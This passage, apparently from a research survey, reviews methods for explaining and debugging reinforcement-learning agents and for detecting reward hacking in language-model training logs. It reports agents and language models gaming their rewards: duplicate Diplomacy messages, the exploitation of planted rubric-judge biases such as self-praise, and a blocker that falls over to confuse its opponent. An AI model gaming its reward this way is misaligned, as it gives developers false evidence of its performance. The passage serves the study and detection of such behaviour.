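Features were more often interpretable in agents that had trained on many different levels. Two researchers judged the features of agents trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels. They considered 4 to 53 percent of features interpretable in the agents trained on 100 levels, and 70 to 96 percent in those trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63 percent of new levels, compared with 99 percent for those trained on 100,000. The judgements were subjective, and *Understanding RL Vision* describes the link between the variety of training levels and interpretability as highly unproven.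 If the link holds, features will be hardest to interpret in agents whose strategies work on the fewest levels.

### Using explanations for repair

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to fix the agent. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), tried to identify the moments in an episode that decided its result. Their model reads whole episodes and predicts the final reward as a weighted sum,

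predicted reward = Σₜ wₜ fₜ

where fₜ is a number summarising step t, calculated from the states and actions up to that point and from similar steps and episodes. The weight wₜ gives the importance of the step.

To check the weights, Guo and colleagues replayed an episode up to an important stretch, replaced the agent's actions there with random ones and then let the agent finish. They scored each explanation as log(p_l) − log(p_d), where p_l is the stretch's share of the episode and p_d is the change in reward as a share of the largest possible change. Lower scores are better. For example, causing half the maximum change scores −2.3 if it takes randomising 5 percent of the steps, and −0.9 if it takes 20 percent. EDGE scored lowest in all three games they tested.

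They then used the important steps to weaken the agent and to repair it. To weaken it, they forced random actions at 30 steps that were often important in games it had won. To repair it, they replayed lost games up to ten times each with random actions at five important steps, and stored any actions that turned the loss into a win. The agent looked up these actions if it met the same state again. The table compares the change in win rate, in percentage points, with the best result from four other ways of choosing the steps.

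| Game | Weakened, EDGE | Weakened, best alternative | Repaired, EDGE | Repaired, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65.5 | −30.3 | +2.8 | +1.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.1 | −33.9 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −43.5 | −41.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

The repairs achieved far less than the attacks because an agent may already be acting well at an important moment. For example, random movement just as the ball arrives will ruin a good Pong player's game. Yu, Guo and colleagues found direct evidence of this with a related method, *AIRS*, in an agent for blockchain mining. They made the agent choose a different action in each of the five states that the method most often marked as critical. Reward rose for two of the states and fell for three.

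Guo and colleagues had much more success when the explanation pointed to a specific cause. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and other researchers had trained a blocker that won by falling over in ways that confused the runner. In games the runner lost, EDGE gave the greatest importance to the steps in which the blocker was falling. This suggested that seeing the blocker's movements was making the runner fall. When Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points, compared with 8.5 to 25.4 points when other methods chose the steps.

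In Carmel and Katz's method, an expert labels pairs of states and actions as desirable or undesirable, and a decision tree learns to tell them apart. The tree then classifies every action during retraining. If an action is classified as undesirable, a positive reward r becomes αr and a negative reward becomes r/α, where α is between 0 and 1. For example, with α = 0.1, a reward of 10 becomes 1 and a reward of −1 becomes −10.

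Carmel and Katz tested this on three agents and compared each with a version trained on the original reward. The first controlled the rate at which a computer sends data, and sometimes slowed down when the network was clear. The penalty reduced these slowdowns by about 60 percent and the traffic-light agent's mistakes by 89.4 percent, and reward held steady or improved in both cases. An agent playing Snake turned away from food for no reason 93 percent less often, but its reward fell by about 1.5 percent. The main drawback was training time, which increased by up to 38 percent for the first agent.

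The tree describes the fault but does not explain why the agent has it. For the data-sending agent, Carmel and Katz had selected the undesirable examples using a threshold of 1.2 on one of the inputs. The main branch of the tree used thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2, so the tree had recovered the rule behind the labels. Recovering such a rule is useful when an expert can recognise a mistake but not define it, and the retraining results show that the description was accurate enough to act on.

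Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, repaired an agent without retraining it. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained one network to estimate its future reward and another to estimate its future risk,

Q_risk(s, a) = the expected value of cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜ₊₂ + …

where c is the cost of breaking a safety rule. They grouped similar states into a graph, as in the policy graphs described earlier, and labelled each group with its average reward and risk. An attack that forced harmful actions in the riskiest groups, at a rate of 50 percent, reduced the agent's safety by about 72 percent. To protect it, Shefin and colleagues added a rule that hands control to a separate safety policy whenever Q_risk exceeds a threshold. The best of the three safety methods they compared was affected very little by the attack.

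This success is only weak evidence that the graph is accurate, because the rule uses the risk estimate for the exact state and action. The graph predicted the original agent's action only 63.4 percent of the time. For the repaired agents, the figure was between 31.7 and 34.3 percent. Shefin and colleagues suggest drawing a new graph after each repair to look for remaining weaknesses, but a graph that mispredicts about two actions in three could easily miss a weakness or show one that does not exist.

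### Finding faults that nobody suspected

Most of these experiments began with a fault or a suspicion. Carmel and Katz needed examples of the mistake before they could train a tree, and Kohler and colleagues knew about the Pong shortcut before they read their program. Interventions are good at confirming a suspected cause in the environment where researchers test it. They give no information about causes that nobody thought to change, so an agent that passes LazyEnemy could still depend on some other regularity in Pong. The same limit applies to the more than 224 modifications that Blüml and colleagues have built for 33 games.

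Yu and colleagues are a partial exception. Their method, AIRS, predicts an episode's final reward from its steps, as EDGE does, but calculates separate weights for each episode. They applied it to agents trained in a Microsoft simulator of attacks on computer networks. In one failed episode, AIRS gave the most weight to an unremarkable step in the middle, and the researchers could not make sense of this. They replayed the episode, changing only the action at that step, and the agent then completed its task.

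Looking more closely, they found that the original agent had become stuck repeating actions against machines it already controlled. They traced this to two errors in the simulator's reward function, which rewarded these pointless actions and lacked a penalty for wasted time. Correcting both raised the success rate from 89.3 to 99.7 percent in one type of network and from 80.5 to 92.5 percent in another. In the first type, correcting either error alone gave almost the whole improvement. In the second, adding only the time penalty raised the success rate to 92.1 percent, while correcting only the reward for pointless actions lowered it slightly, to 78.5 percent. Microsoft acknowledged both findings.

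The researchers found these reward flaws by studying an explanation, without anyone having planted the errors or told them where to look. But the discovery depended on people noticing that the explanation was strange, and on an episode that had visibly failed. Reward hacking usually produces episodes that score well, so developers have much less reason to examine them.

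## Studies with people: finding an agent's goal or fault

Yu and colleagues found the errors in Microsoft's reward function because an explanation seemed strange to them. Other people might have accepted it or drawn the wrong conclusion. To measure how often people reach the right conclusion, researchers need an agent whose goal or fault they already know.

Researchers can plant a fault, for example by hiding part of the screen from the agent. They can also train several agents on different rewards and ask people which reward each one learned from. A planted fault gives a more dependable answer key, because agents do not always pursue what their reward seems to favour. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a Pacman agent that concentrated on normal pills, although it earned 1 point for each of them, compared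 with 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for each ghost it ate. Scoring answers by the size of the rewards would have penalised anyone who described this agent correctly.

### Ratings and objective measures

Many studies ask participants how well they understood an explanation or how satisfied they were with it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such ratings record opinions, and that researchers often treat high ratings as proof that an explanation works. They recommend measuring actionability, an explanation's ability to affect what people do. They propose five objective measures for debugging.

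| Measure | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Whether people can predict what the agent does next | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term behaviour |
| Goal | Whether people can pick the agent's goal from a list | Requires a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Whether people can predict what the agent is trying to do over the next few actions | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
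| Counterfactual policy | Whether people can identify a change to the state that would change the action | The smallest such change is expensive to compute |
| Time taken | How quickly people answer | Very noisy |

Each measure is also unsuitable for testing some explanations. For example, asking people to predict the agent's next action can't test an explanation that states that action. Choosing a goal from a list is easier than debugging, where the developer has to come up with the possibilities.

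### An agent that could not see its own ship

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, ran an early study with a planted fault, using two Space Invaders agents, one normal and one that could not see its own ship. Sixty people with no expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then tried to identify which agent had a faulty sensor and whether it was blind to the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers.

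Next, the participants examined 20 pairs of screens, ten for each agent. Each pair showed a real screen and a similar one on which the agent would act differently, with the differences highlighted. For half the participants, a neural network generated the second screen. For the others, it was the most similar real screen the researchers could find among 25 million stored frames. All participants noted which objects each agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their own notes and answered the original questions again.

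| Which agent is faulty? | Generated screens: before | Generated screens: after | Stored screens: before | Stored screens: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Among participants shown generated screens, the share of correct answers rose from 57 to 90 percent. None of them had identified the specific flaw from the videos, but 60 percent did after seeing the screens. The faulty agent's ship never moved in the generated screens, which was a useful clue. It sometimes moved in the stored screens, because even the nearest frame could differ from the original in many ways.

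The fall from 19 to 14 correct answers could be due to chance. One passage of the paper reports a significant improvement in this group too, but the paper's counts contradict it. Both groups had the same extra time and the same chart, so these can't explain why only the people with generated screens improved. But all 60 participants described the explanations as useful, so their opinions did not reveal that only one kind worked.

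The participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty, and they had a normal agent for comparison. A developer may have neither advantage. The participants also needed several examples. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) repeated the comparison with a second way of generating screens and found that the normal agent's ship moved in only some of them, so a single screen on which the ship stays still is weak evidence of the fault.

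### Identifying a goal in Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared four kinds of explanation on the same task. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards:

- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for each pill or ghost.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for each timestep without losing a life.
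- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for each timestep alive.

The researchers recruited 100 people online from North America and the UK. For each question, participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals they thought the agent was pursuing. They answered four questions for each kind of explanation, making 400 answers per kind, and rated their confidence in each answer.

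Two of the explanations were about the future. One was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, and the other used text and a chart to show the agent's predicted rewards over the next 40 timesteps. The remaining two were only about the next action. One was a sentence describing it, and the other was a saliency map of the parts of the screen that most influenced it. In the table, confident answers are those that participants marked "confident" or "very confident".

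| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers, out of 400 | Correct when confident | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would get about 25 percent of the answers right, and with 400 independent answers the result would usually be within about 4 percentage points of that. Participants therefore did no better than chance with the action descriptions or the saliency maps. With the videos, 44 of the 100 participants answered at least three of their four questions correctly, compared with about five expected from guessing.

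The videos were the only explanation that worked for all four goals, although accuracy ranged from 40.5 percent for eating dots to 69.3 percent for eating pills and ghosts. People confused goals that lead to similar play. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, they chose pills and ghosts about as often as the correct answer. Only the videos showed the agent playing. The study had no group that watched ordinary recordings, so it is unclear how much of the videos' advantage came from choosing a similar situation and how much from showing more of the agent's behaviour.

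The reward forecasts ranked second largely because of one goal. Accuracy was 50.5 percent for the agent trying to lose a life, but averaged about 30 percent for the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify its goal from a minus sign. This clue would be much less useful in debugging, because a developer normally knows the reward already and wants to find out what the agent learned from it.

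Accuracy with the action descriptions was similarly uneven, at 46.5 percent for the survival goal and about 23 percent on average for the others. Participants chose survival 144 times, although it was correct only 100 times, which raised their score on that goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than trying to die. However, participants chose pills and ghosts least often, only 59 times, so a reluctance to suspect irrational goals cannot fully explain their choices.

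### Why the saliency maps misled people

For all four agents, the most common answer from people shown a saliency map was wrong. They most often thought that the dot-eating agent was after pills and ghosts, and that the agent after pills and ghosts was trying to survive. They most often thought that the agent trying to survive was after pills and ghosts, and that the agent trying to die was eating dots.

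Towers and colleagues explain that a saliency map helps only if people and the network treat the same features as important for the same goal. In Ms. Pacman, an agent whose goal is to be caught needs to track the ghosts as much as one whose goal is to escape. The earlier tests on Atari agents showed that a saliency map does not reveal which action a highlighted object favours, so it may not distinguish these goals.

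The participants were also overconfident. They were confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. With action descriptions, the 48 "very confident" answers were correct only 21 percent of the time, a lower rate than at any other confidence level. Confidence was more informative with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 percent for "unconfident" answers to 60 percent for "very confident" ones.

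Ratings of whole explanations were a poor guide to accuracy. People rated the action descriptions almost as highly as the videos for understanding, although accuracy was 24 points lower with the descriptions. They gave the reward forecasts the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, even though the forecasts came second on accuracy.

The low scores may partly reflect the participants and the set-up. Nobody answered more than 9 of the 16 questions correctly, some people found the instructions or explanations confusing, and the survey had no attention checks after it began. The agents also made moves that did not suit their own goals. Reinforcement-learning specialists might do better, especially with more time.

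Each question also concerned a single moment. If Ms. Pacman turns left towards a dot and away from a ghost, her goal could be to eat dots or to survive, and even a perfect explanation of that move might not show which. A developer who examined many moments could rule out more goals, but more examples would help less with the saliency maps, because participants consistently made the same kinds of mistakes with them.

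### How HIGHLIGHTS selects clips

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced an algorithm that selects clips for a developer who can watch only a few moments of an agent's behaviour. It ranks moments by the importance rule described earlier, the gap in value between the best and worst available actions. In the experiments, the algorithm ran 50 simulated games and kept the five most important moments, showing each in a 40-step clip that included 10 steps after the moment. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already selected and keeps the more important of the two, so that the clips show a wider range of situations. People who watched the selected clips chose the better Pac-Man agent more often than people who watched random clips or the start of the games.

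Finding a fault is a different task from comparing agents' skill, and the rule can miss several kinds of fault. It relies on the agent's own value estimates, so it may overlook dangers the agent does not detect. Suppose the highway agent detects a car close ahead and values slowing down at 10, changing lane at 9 and accelerating at −20, which gives the state an importance of 30. If the agent fails to detect the car, it might value the same actions at 10, 9 and 11. The importance would be only 2, and the summary could leave out the moment before a crash.

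The rule can also favour states where the decision is easy. In the first case, slowing down and changing lane are almost equally good, and the score is high only because of accelerating, which the agent is unlikely to do. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* instead uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, which would be 1 in both cases. This version would no longer rank the easy decision highly, but it would still miss the undetected car.

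A summary also gives little idea of how often a behaviour occurs, particularly if it is made with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which removes similar clips. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that selecting states with the largest value gaps tends to show an agent at its best, and looks for other kinds of moments that reveal its limitations.

Even well-chosen clips can mislead if they all come from familiar situations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal in a small maze of four rooms, always starting from the same room. Participants watched ten clips, then tried to recognise how the agent would behave when it started from a different room, where it usually failed. They chose from three options, so guessing would be correct 33.3 percent of the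 time.

People who watched clips of "critical states", in which the agent strongly preferred one action, were correct 14.6 percent of the time, and people who watched random clips were correct 4 percent of the time. Both groups saw only competent behaviour, and Frost and colleagues observed that some people assumed an agent that did well in one place would do well everywhere. A third group watched the agent start from many different places and scored 36.4 percent, which was significantly better than the other groups but hardly better than guessing. Each group had only ten people, and the kind of clip made no significant difference when participants instead predicted whether the agent would succeed.

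### Letting people ask for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) lets people request clips of particular behaviour, whereas viewers of HIGHLIGHTS cannot choose what they see. An expert defines simple statements about the state, such as "the car is in lane 1" or "the car is behind another car", and the system checks which are true at each step of its recordings. Users then choose from menus how a clip should start and end, and what should happen in between.

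The system translates these choices into temporal logic, a formal language for describing events over time. Suppose a user wants to see the car start in lane 1 behind another car and stay behind a car until it reaches lane 4. The query is

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step" and U means "until". The system searches its recordings for matching stretches, and the user can watch them and refine the query. In a usability study with 40 people from the general public, participants were correct about 90 percent of the time on four of six multiple-choice questions about queries.

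To test whether ASQ-IT helps people find faults, Amitai and colleagues built highway agents that switched between two policies. In the main task, the agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. It then switched to the second policy and tried to hit other cars. The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT and five watched up to 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

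The participants first watched two clips of the fault and suggested what triggered it. They then used their system to check their ideas and gave a final answer. An exact answer scored 3, an exact answer among several suggestions scored 2, and a partly correct answer scored 1.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking | 1.88 | 1.4 |
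| People who suggested the exact trigger before checking | 2 | 4 |
| People who gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The HIGHLIGHTS users were better at guessing the trigger but worse at confirming it. Three had the right answer and abandoned it for a more general one. Their clips tended to show the moments around a near-crash and often left out the trigger. One participant said that even 100 clips would not help, because the task required evidence that could refute an idea. ASQ-IT users could search for that evidence. For example, one checked whether the lane mattered by looking for clips in which the car was above another in any lane.

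The numbers are too small to show that ASQ-IT is better. If the two systems were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference in exact final answers at least this favourable to ASQ-IT about 32 percent of the time. The scoring also exaggerates the HIGHLIGHTS users' decline, because the final answer had to be a single suggestion and nobody could score 2 again. One of the researchers conducted every interview, which may have influenced participants in both groups.

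The planted fault also suited the system. Its trigger was a combination of two statements already in the menus. Some participants suspected that speed was the cause, but they could not test this with the menus. The second policy took over every time the trigger occurred, so one clip of normal driving after a suspected trigger was enough to rule it out. If a fault followed its trigger only 30 percent of the time, four independent clips would all look normal in 24 percent of cases (0.7⁴), and a user could wrongly reject the correct trigger.

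### Measuring repairs instead of answers

A person can name a fault correctly without knowing enough to fix it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose judging explanations by how well they help someone repair a broken agent. They would plant faults in agents and give an AI coding agent one explanation method at a time. The repair score is

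(P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where the three values of P are the agent's performance after the repair, before the repair and without the fault. The main score has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If a broken agent scores 40 and a healthy one 100, a repair that raises performance to 85 earns 0.75. If the coder reaches 70 without any explanation, which earns 0.5, the explanation gets credit only for the difference of 0.25.

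One planned fault changes the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3 in a treasure-collecting game. A treasure worth 1 that is one step away then has a discounted value of 0.3, while a treasure worth 10 that is three steps away has a discounted value of 0.27. The agent therefore takes the small treasure. A developer who saw only this behaviour might conclude that the reward for large treasures was too low.

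Rachum and colleagues have published a study design but no results. They predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real but irrelevant symptom. An explanation that helps an AI coder may not help a person. They plan to compare the AI coder's judgements with those of about 12 people who have software experience.

### Policies that are still changing

These studies all used agents that had finished training. An ASQ-IT session lasted 45 minutes on average, and if a developer spent that long finding a fault during training, the policy could go through many more updates in the meantime. The developer would also need new recordings to see how the updated policy behaves.

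Amir and Amir point out that HIGHLIGHTS can run during an agent's training without extra overhead. However, the clips would then come from different checkpoints, and their importance scores might not be comparable. If value estimates grow as the agent improves, later moments could replace earlier ones just because the estimates are larger.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present Obj-Disco, a method that uses changes in a language model's responses between successive checkpoints to work out what its reward favours. A second language model suggests objectives in plain words, such as conciseness. The method keeps the one that best explains the part of the reward that earlier objectives do not, and repeats this until it has the number of objectives the user requested.

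When Chen and colleagues knew the true objectives, the method accounted for more than 90 percent of the reward signal. In studies with people, the objectives it produced also explained the final policy's behaviour better than those from other methods. In a case study of safety training, it detected that the reward was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, which the other methods rarely detected.

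The method needs checkpoints from the whole run, so it explains training only after the run has finished. It also accepts an objective only if the model's score on it follows a predictable trend, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off. This filters out noise but could also exclude an unwanted behaviour that appears suddenly, fades and returns.

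## Finding reward hacks in records of language-model training

Training a language model by reinforcement learning can produce thousands of transcripts, some as long as a short book. If the model has learned to exploit its reward, the transcripts often contain evidence of it, but developers cannot read them all and may not know which pattern to look for. They can search the transcripts with SAEs or, more simply, have another language model read them.

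Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried both on a model learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and negotiate alliances that they often break. The policy was a large Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. It improved in one training run but not in the other. Each run had 25 training steps of 128 games, which makes 6,400 trajectories of about 50,000 tokens each. Most of the results come from 900 trajectories in the successful run.

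Yan and colleagues fed the finished transcripts to a model other than the policy, Gemma 3, and recorded which of its roughly 262,000 SAE features became active. They cut each transcript into windows of 1,024 tokens, starting 512 tokens apart, and counted only activations on text that the policy had written. Because the features come from Gemma, they can label a message as imperial rhetoric, for example, but they give no information about the computation inside the policy that produced it.

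Using a separate model makes checkpoints easier to compare. Gemma and its SAE stay the same, so any change in a feature's activity must come from the transcripts, whereas the policy's own activations can drift during training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely used SAEs to track how a model's internal representations change over training.

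For each feature, Yan and colleagues combined the activations in a trajectory into a single number, such as their sum or maximum, and correlated that number with the training step. They had a language model describe the features with the strongest correlations, then had a model group those that captured similar behaviour. One group contained four features related to Napoleon, and two of these, for "empire" and "royal titles", rose sharply at step 13.

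They also produced hypotheses without an SAE. One language model summarised each trajectory and then each batch of summaries, and another used the results to suggest how the agent had changed. The summaries showed broad shifts, such as alliances against Germany and fewer mistakes with the game's tools. The SAE features captured details of wording that the summaries mostly missed, including ultimatums and the imperial role-play.

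### Duplicate messages and diary entries

The agent earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained, plus some smaller rewards, including 0.02 for every message sent during a movement phase. Fifty messages therefore earned as much as a supply centre. One SAE feature responded to duplicate messages, which became more common late in training. Repeating messages is a simple reward hack, because each repeat earns 0.02 even if it adds nothing to the negotiation.

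While looking into this, Yan and colleagues noticed that the agent had also started writing duplicate entries in the diary it kept for notes, although diary entries earned no reward. A second feature tracked the duplicate entries, and a search for matching text confirmed that both behaviours had increased. The researchers conclude that a reward hack can spread to similar actions that earn no reward.

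The result could have other causes. GRPO gave each trajectory a single score, so an update that reinforced a game with many messages also reinforced everything else in that game, including the diary entries. The model may also have become more repetitive in general. Retraining without the message reward would show whether the duplicate diary entries depended on that reward, but Yan and colleagues had only one successful run and did not try this.

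The SAE drew the researchers' attention to the repetition, and once they knew what to look for, an ordinary text search could count it. In their comparison of the two runs, a feature linked to the tool call that ends a phase of the game became more active from step 6 in the successful run but stayed flat in the other. The rewards did not diverge until step 9. Three steps of warning would be useful in a 25-step run, but counting the tool calls would probably have given the same warning, once the researchers knew to count them. With only one run of each kind, it is also uncertain whether a flat feature would predict failure in a third.

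### Telling early training from late

Yan and colleagues tested their hypotheses by showing language-model judges two 250-token samples, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and asking which came later. The judges answered once without help and once after reading a hypothesis, such as that imperial role-play increases with training. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment also rated whether hypotheses were helpful and whether they were clear enough to apply, without knowing which method had produced them.

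| Source of hypothesis | Significantly helped the judges | Rated helpful | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped SAE features | 26 of 29 | 85% | 83% |
| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 | 63% | 72% |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 | 90% | 86% |

The developers therefore gave their highest ratings to the hypotheses that helped the judges least. The counts need some caution, however. Yan and colleagues list three examples from each source, and all six from single features and summaries have p-values above 0.05, the usual limit for significance. It is unclear how these examples fit with the nine and three hypotheses that they count as significant.

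The sampling also biased the test towards confirming the hypotheses. For a feature that was supposed to increase, the late sample came from text where the feature was active, while the early sample was random. If a feature appears in 10 percent of samples throughout training, a judge who believes that it increases will still choose the late sample 95 percent of the time. Success in this test therefore mainly shows that a reader can recognise the feature. The evidence that the feature increased comes from its correlation with the training step.

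Yan and colleagues checked for this problem by drawing both samples at random. The average gain from feature hypotheses fell from 8 to 7 percentage points, which suggests that the problem had little effect on the average. The best grouped features had gains of 44 to 53 points, but the check does not include a separate result for them.

### Hypotheses that misled people

In a second study, 32 people compared early and late samples in the same way. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Seven of the 12 grouped features improved accuracy, as did one of the six hypotheses from summaries. Accuracy was 100 percent with the hypothesis that territorial language increases, 25 percent with the hypothesis that the agent becomes more deceptive, and zero with the hypothesis that it has less trouble submitting orders.

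A plausible hypothesis can therefore be worse than none, because it gives people a reason to choose the wrong sample. The evidence for this is limited, since each person answered at most five questions with a hypothesis and the average hypothesis received fewer than nine answers. Even if the summary hypotheses had no effect, at least five of the six would fall below the baseline by chance about 11 percent of the time.

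The samples may also have been too short to test claims about strategy. A passage of 250 tokens is half a percent of a typical trajectory. It can contain a royal title or an ultimatum, but a reader cannot tell from it whether an agent has become better at avoiding early elimination. To recognise deception, a reader needs to see both the promise of peace and the later orders that break it, which may be thousands of tokens apart. The short samples were also a problem for some hypotheses about wording, as several pairs meant to test the use of foreign languages contained no foreign language.

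Yan and colleagues suspect that longer samples would help, particularly with the summary hypotheses. A fairer test of deception would include all the agent's messages to one player during a game year and the orders that followed. The poor results for summaries are weak evidence that the hypotheses were false. The SAE has a similar limitation because Gemma processed at most 1,024 tokens at a time and could not connect a promise to a much later betrayal.

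In another test, Yan and colleagues added ten hypotheses, with examples, to the instructions of an untrained model playing France in whole games. Its average score was 43.65 over ten games, compared with 38.20 over ten games without the additions. They report a p-value of 0.006, but that matches their averages and spreads only if each group had twenty games. With ten, the p-value is about 0.05. The result suggests that some of the hypotheses describe effective play, but it doesn't show that they reveal faults.

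### Dating the start of a known hack

Nobody knew in advance what the Diplomacy agent would learn, so there was no answer key. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created one by planting hacks. In rubric-based training, a language model acts as a judge and scores each response against written criteria. The policy can earn reward by appealing to the judge's biases instead of improving its answers. Wang and colleagues added a known bias to the score:

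reward = normal score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the response has a chosen quirk and 0 otherwise. The four quirks were particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained a small Qwen3 model with each quirk on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

A hack usually spreads gradually, so the date of its onset depends on how onset is defined. Wang and colleagues required the average bonus to reach a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, meaning that roughly 16 to 24 percent of responses had earned it. The quirk also had to appear in 15, 20, 25 or 30 percent of the highest-scoring responses. They found the first training step that met each of the 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common step as the onset, with the earliest and latest steps as the ends of an interval.

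The detectors were all language models reading the training logs. They could see the responses and either the total reward or, in one case, the model's reasoning, but not the bonus. The simplest was a fixed monitor that read three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The most elaborate, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), compared early and late responses, suggested a shortcut, wrote code to measure how common it was and then searched for the step where it began to spread. Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with several models. The table shows the step at which each detector estimated that the hack began.

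| Run | Onset (interval) | RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | Claude Code with Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 121 | 283 |
| Health, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | 110 | No alert |
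| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | 90 | No alert |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | 450 | No alert |
| Total error in steps | | 120 | 198 | 274 | 217 (three runs) |
| Total distance outside intervals | | 11 | 80 | 224 | 172 (three runs) |

RHDA did best. Its only large error was in the format run, where the hack developed slowly, and even there its prediction fell inside the interval. Claude Code was less accurate with the same Qwen model, so the search procedure mattered as well as the model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation on four of the runs, the fixed monitor's answers for the same run typically varied by about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for RHDA.

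RHDA was less reliable at naming the hack. In the health run with favoured words, the policy had learned to end its answers with phrases like "feel free to ask". RHDA cited this phrase as evidence but labelled the hack "length inflation". In the tone run, it labelled the hack as padding with commentary about the answer. A developer who trusted these labels might penalise long answers and leave the real hack in place.

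The test was also easier than monitoring a live run, because the detectors had the complete logs. They could start at the end of training, where the hack was obvious, and work backwards. When Wang and colleagues limited the number of searches RHDA could make, it often placed the onset near the end of the run. All six runs contained a hack, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

The onset of hacking can vary even when developers repeat the same training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which language models learned to write code, and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. They used five runs of each training recipe to predict the median onset in five others, with an average error of 24 percent. The dates in the table therefore describe six particular runs, and another run with the same settings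 could start hacking much earlier or later.

### Checking features against simple cues

Wang and colleagues did not test an interpretability tool, so their study can't show whether an SAE would have found the hacks sooner. Running the Diplomacy method on the same six logs would allow a direct comparison. The available evidence is less direct, but it shows why any such comparison also needs a simple text-based method.

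Nagilla (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, used rewards to select training data for a sparse autoencoder on a Llama model. A small subset of the autoencoder's 16,384 features clearly separated good solutions from bad ones, but Nagilla found that these features mostly detected whether a solution was complete rather than the quality of its reasoning. Of the good solutions, 99 percent boxed their final answer, compared with 69 percent of the bad ones. Length, a finished reasoning section and a boxed answer were enough to rank a good solution above a bad one 70 percent of the time. A classifier that used only word frequencies did so 75 to 83 percent of the time.

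The same confusion could affect SAEs applied to the policy's own activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a language model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. It then used SAE features to estimate whether a response was a hack while the model was still writing it. The two sets of training examples may also differ in style or subject, and a detector could learn those differences instead of reward hacking.

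### Reconstructing the reward from behaviour

Reading transcripts shows what a model does but not what its training favoured. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover this by comparing the trained model with the version from before reinforcement learning. If training made some responses more likely, the method infers that it must have rewarded them:

R(x, τ) = log [π(τ | x) / π₀(τ | x)] + log Z(x)

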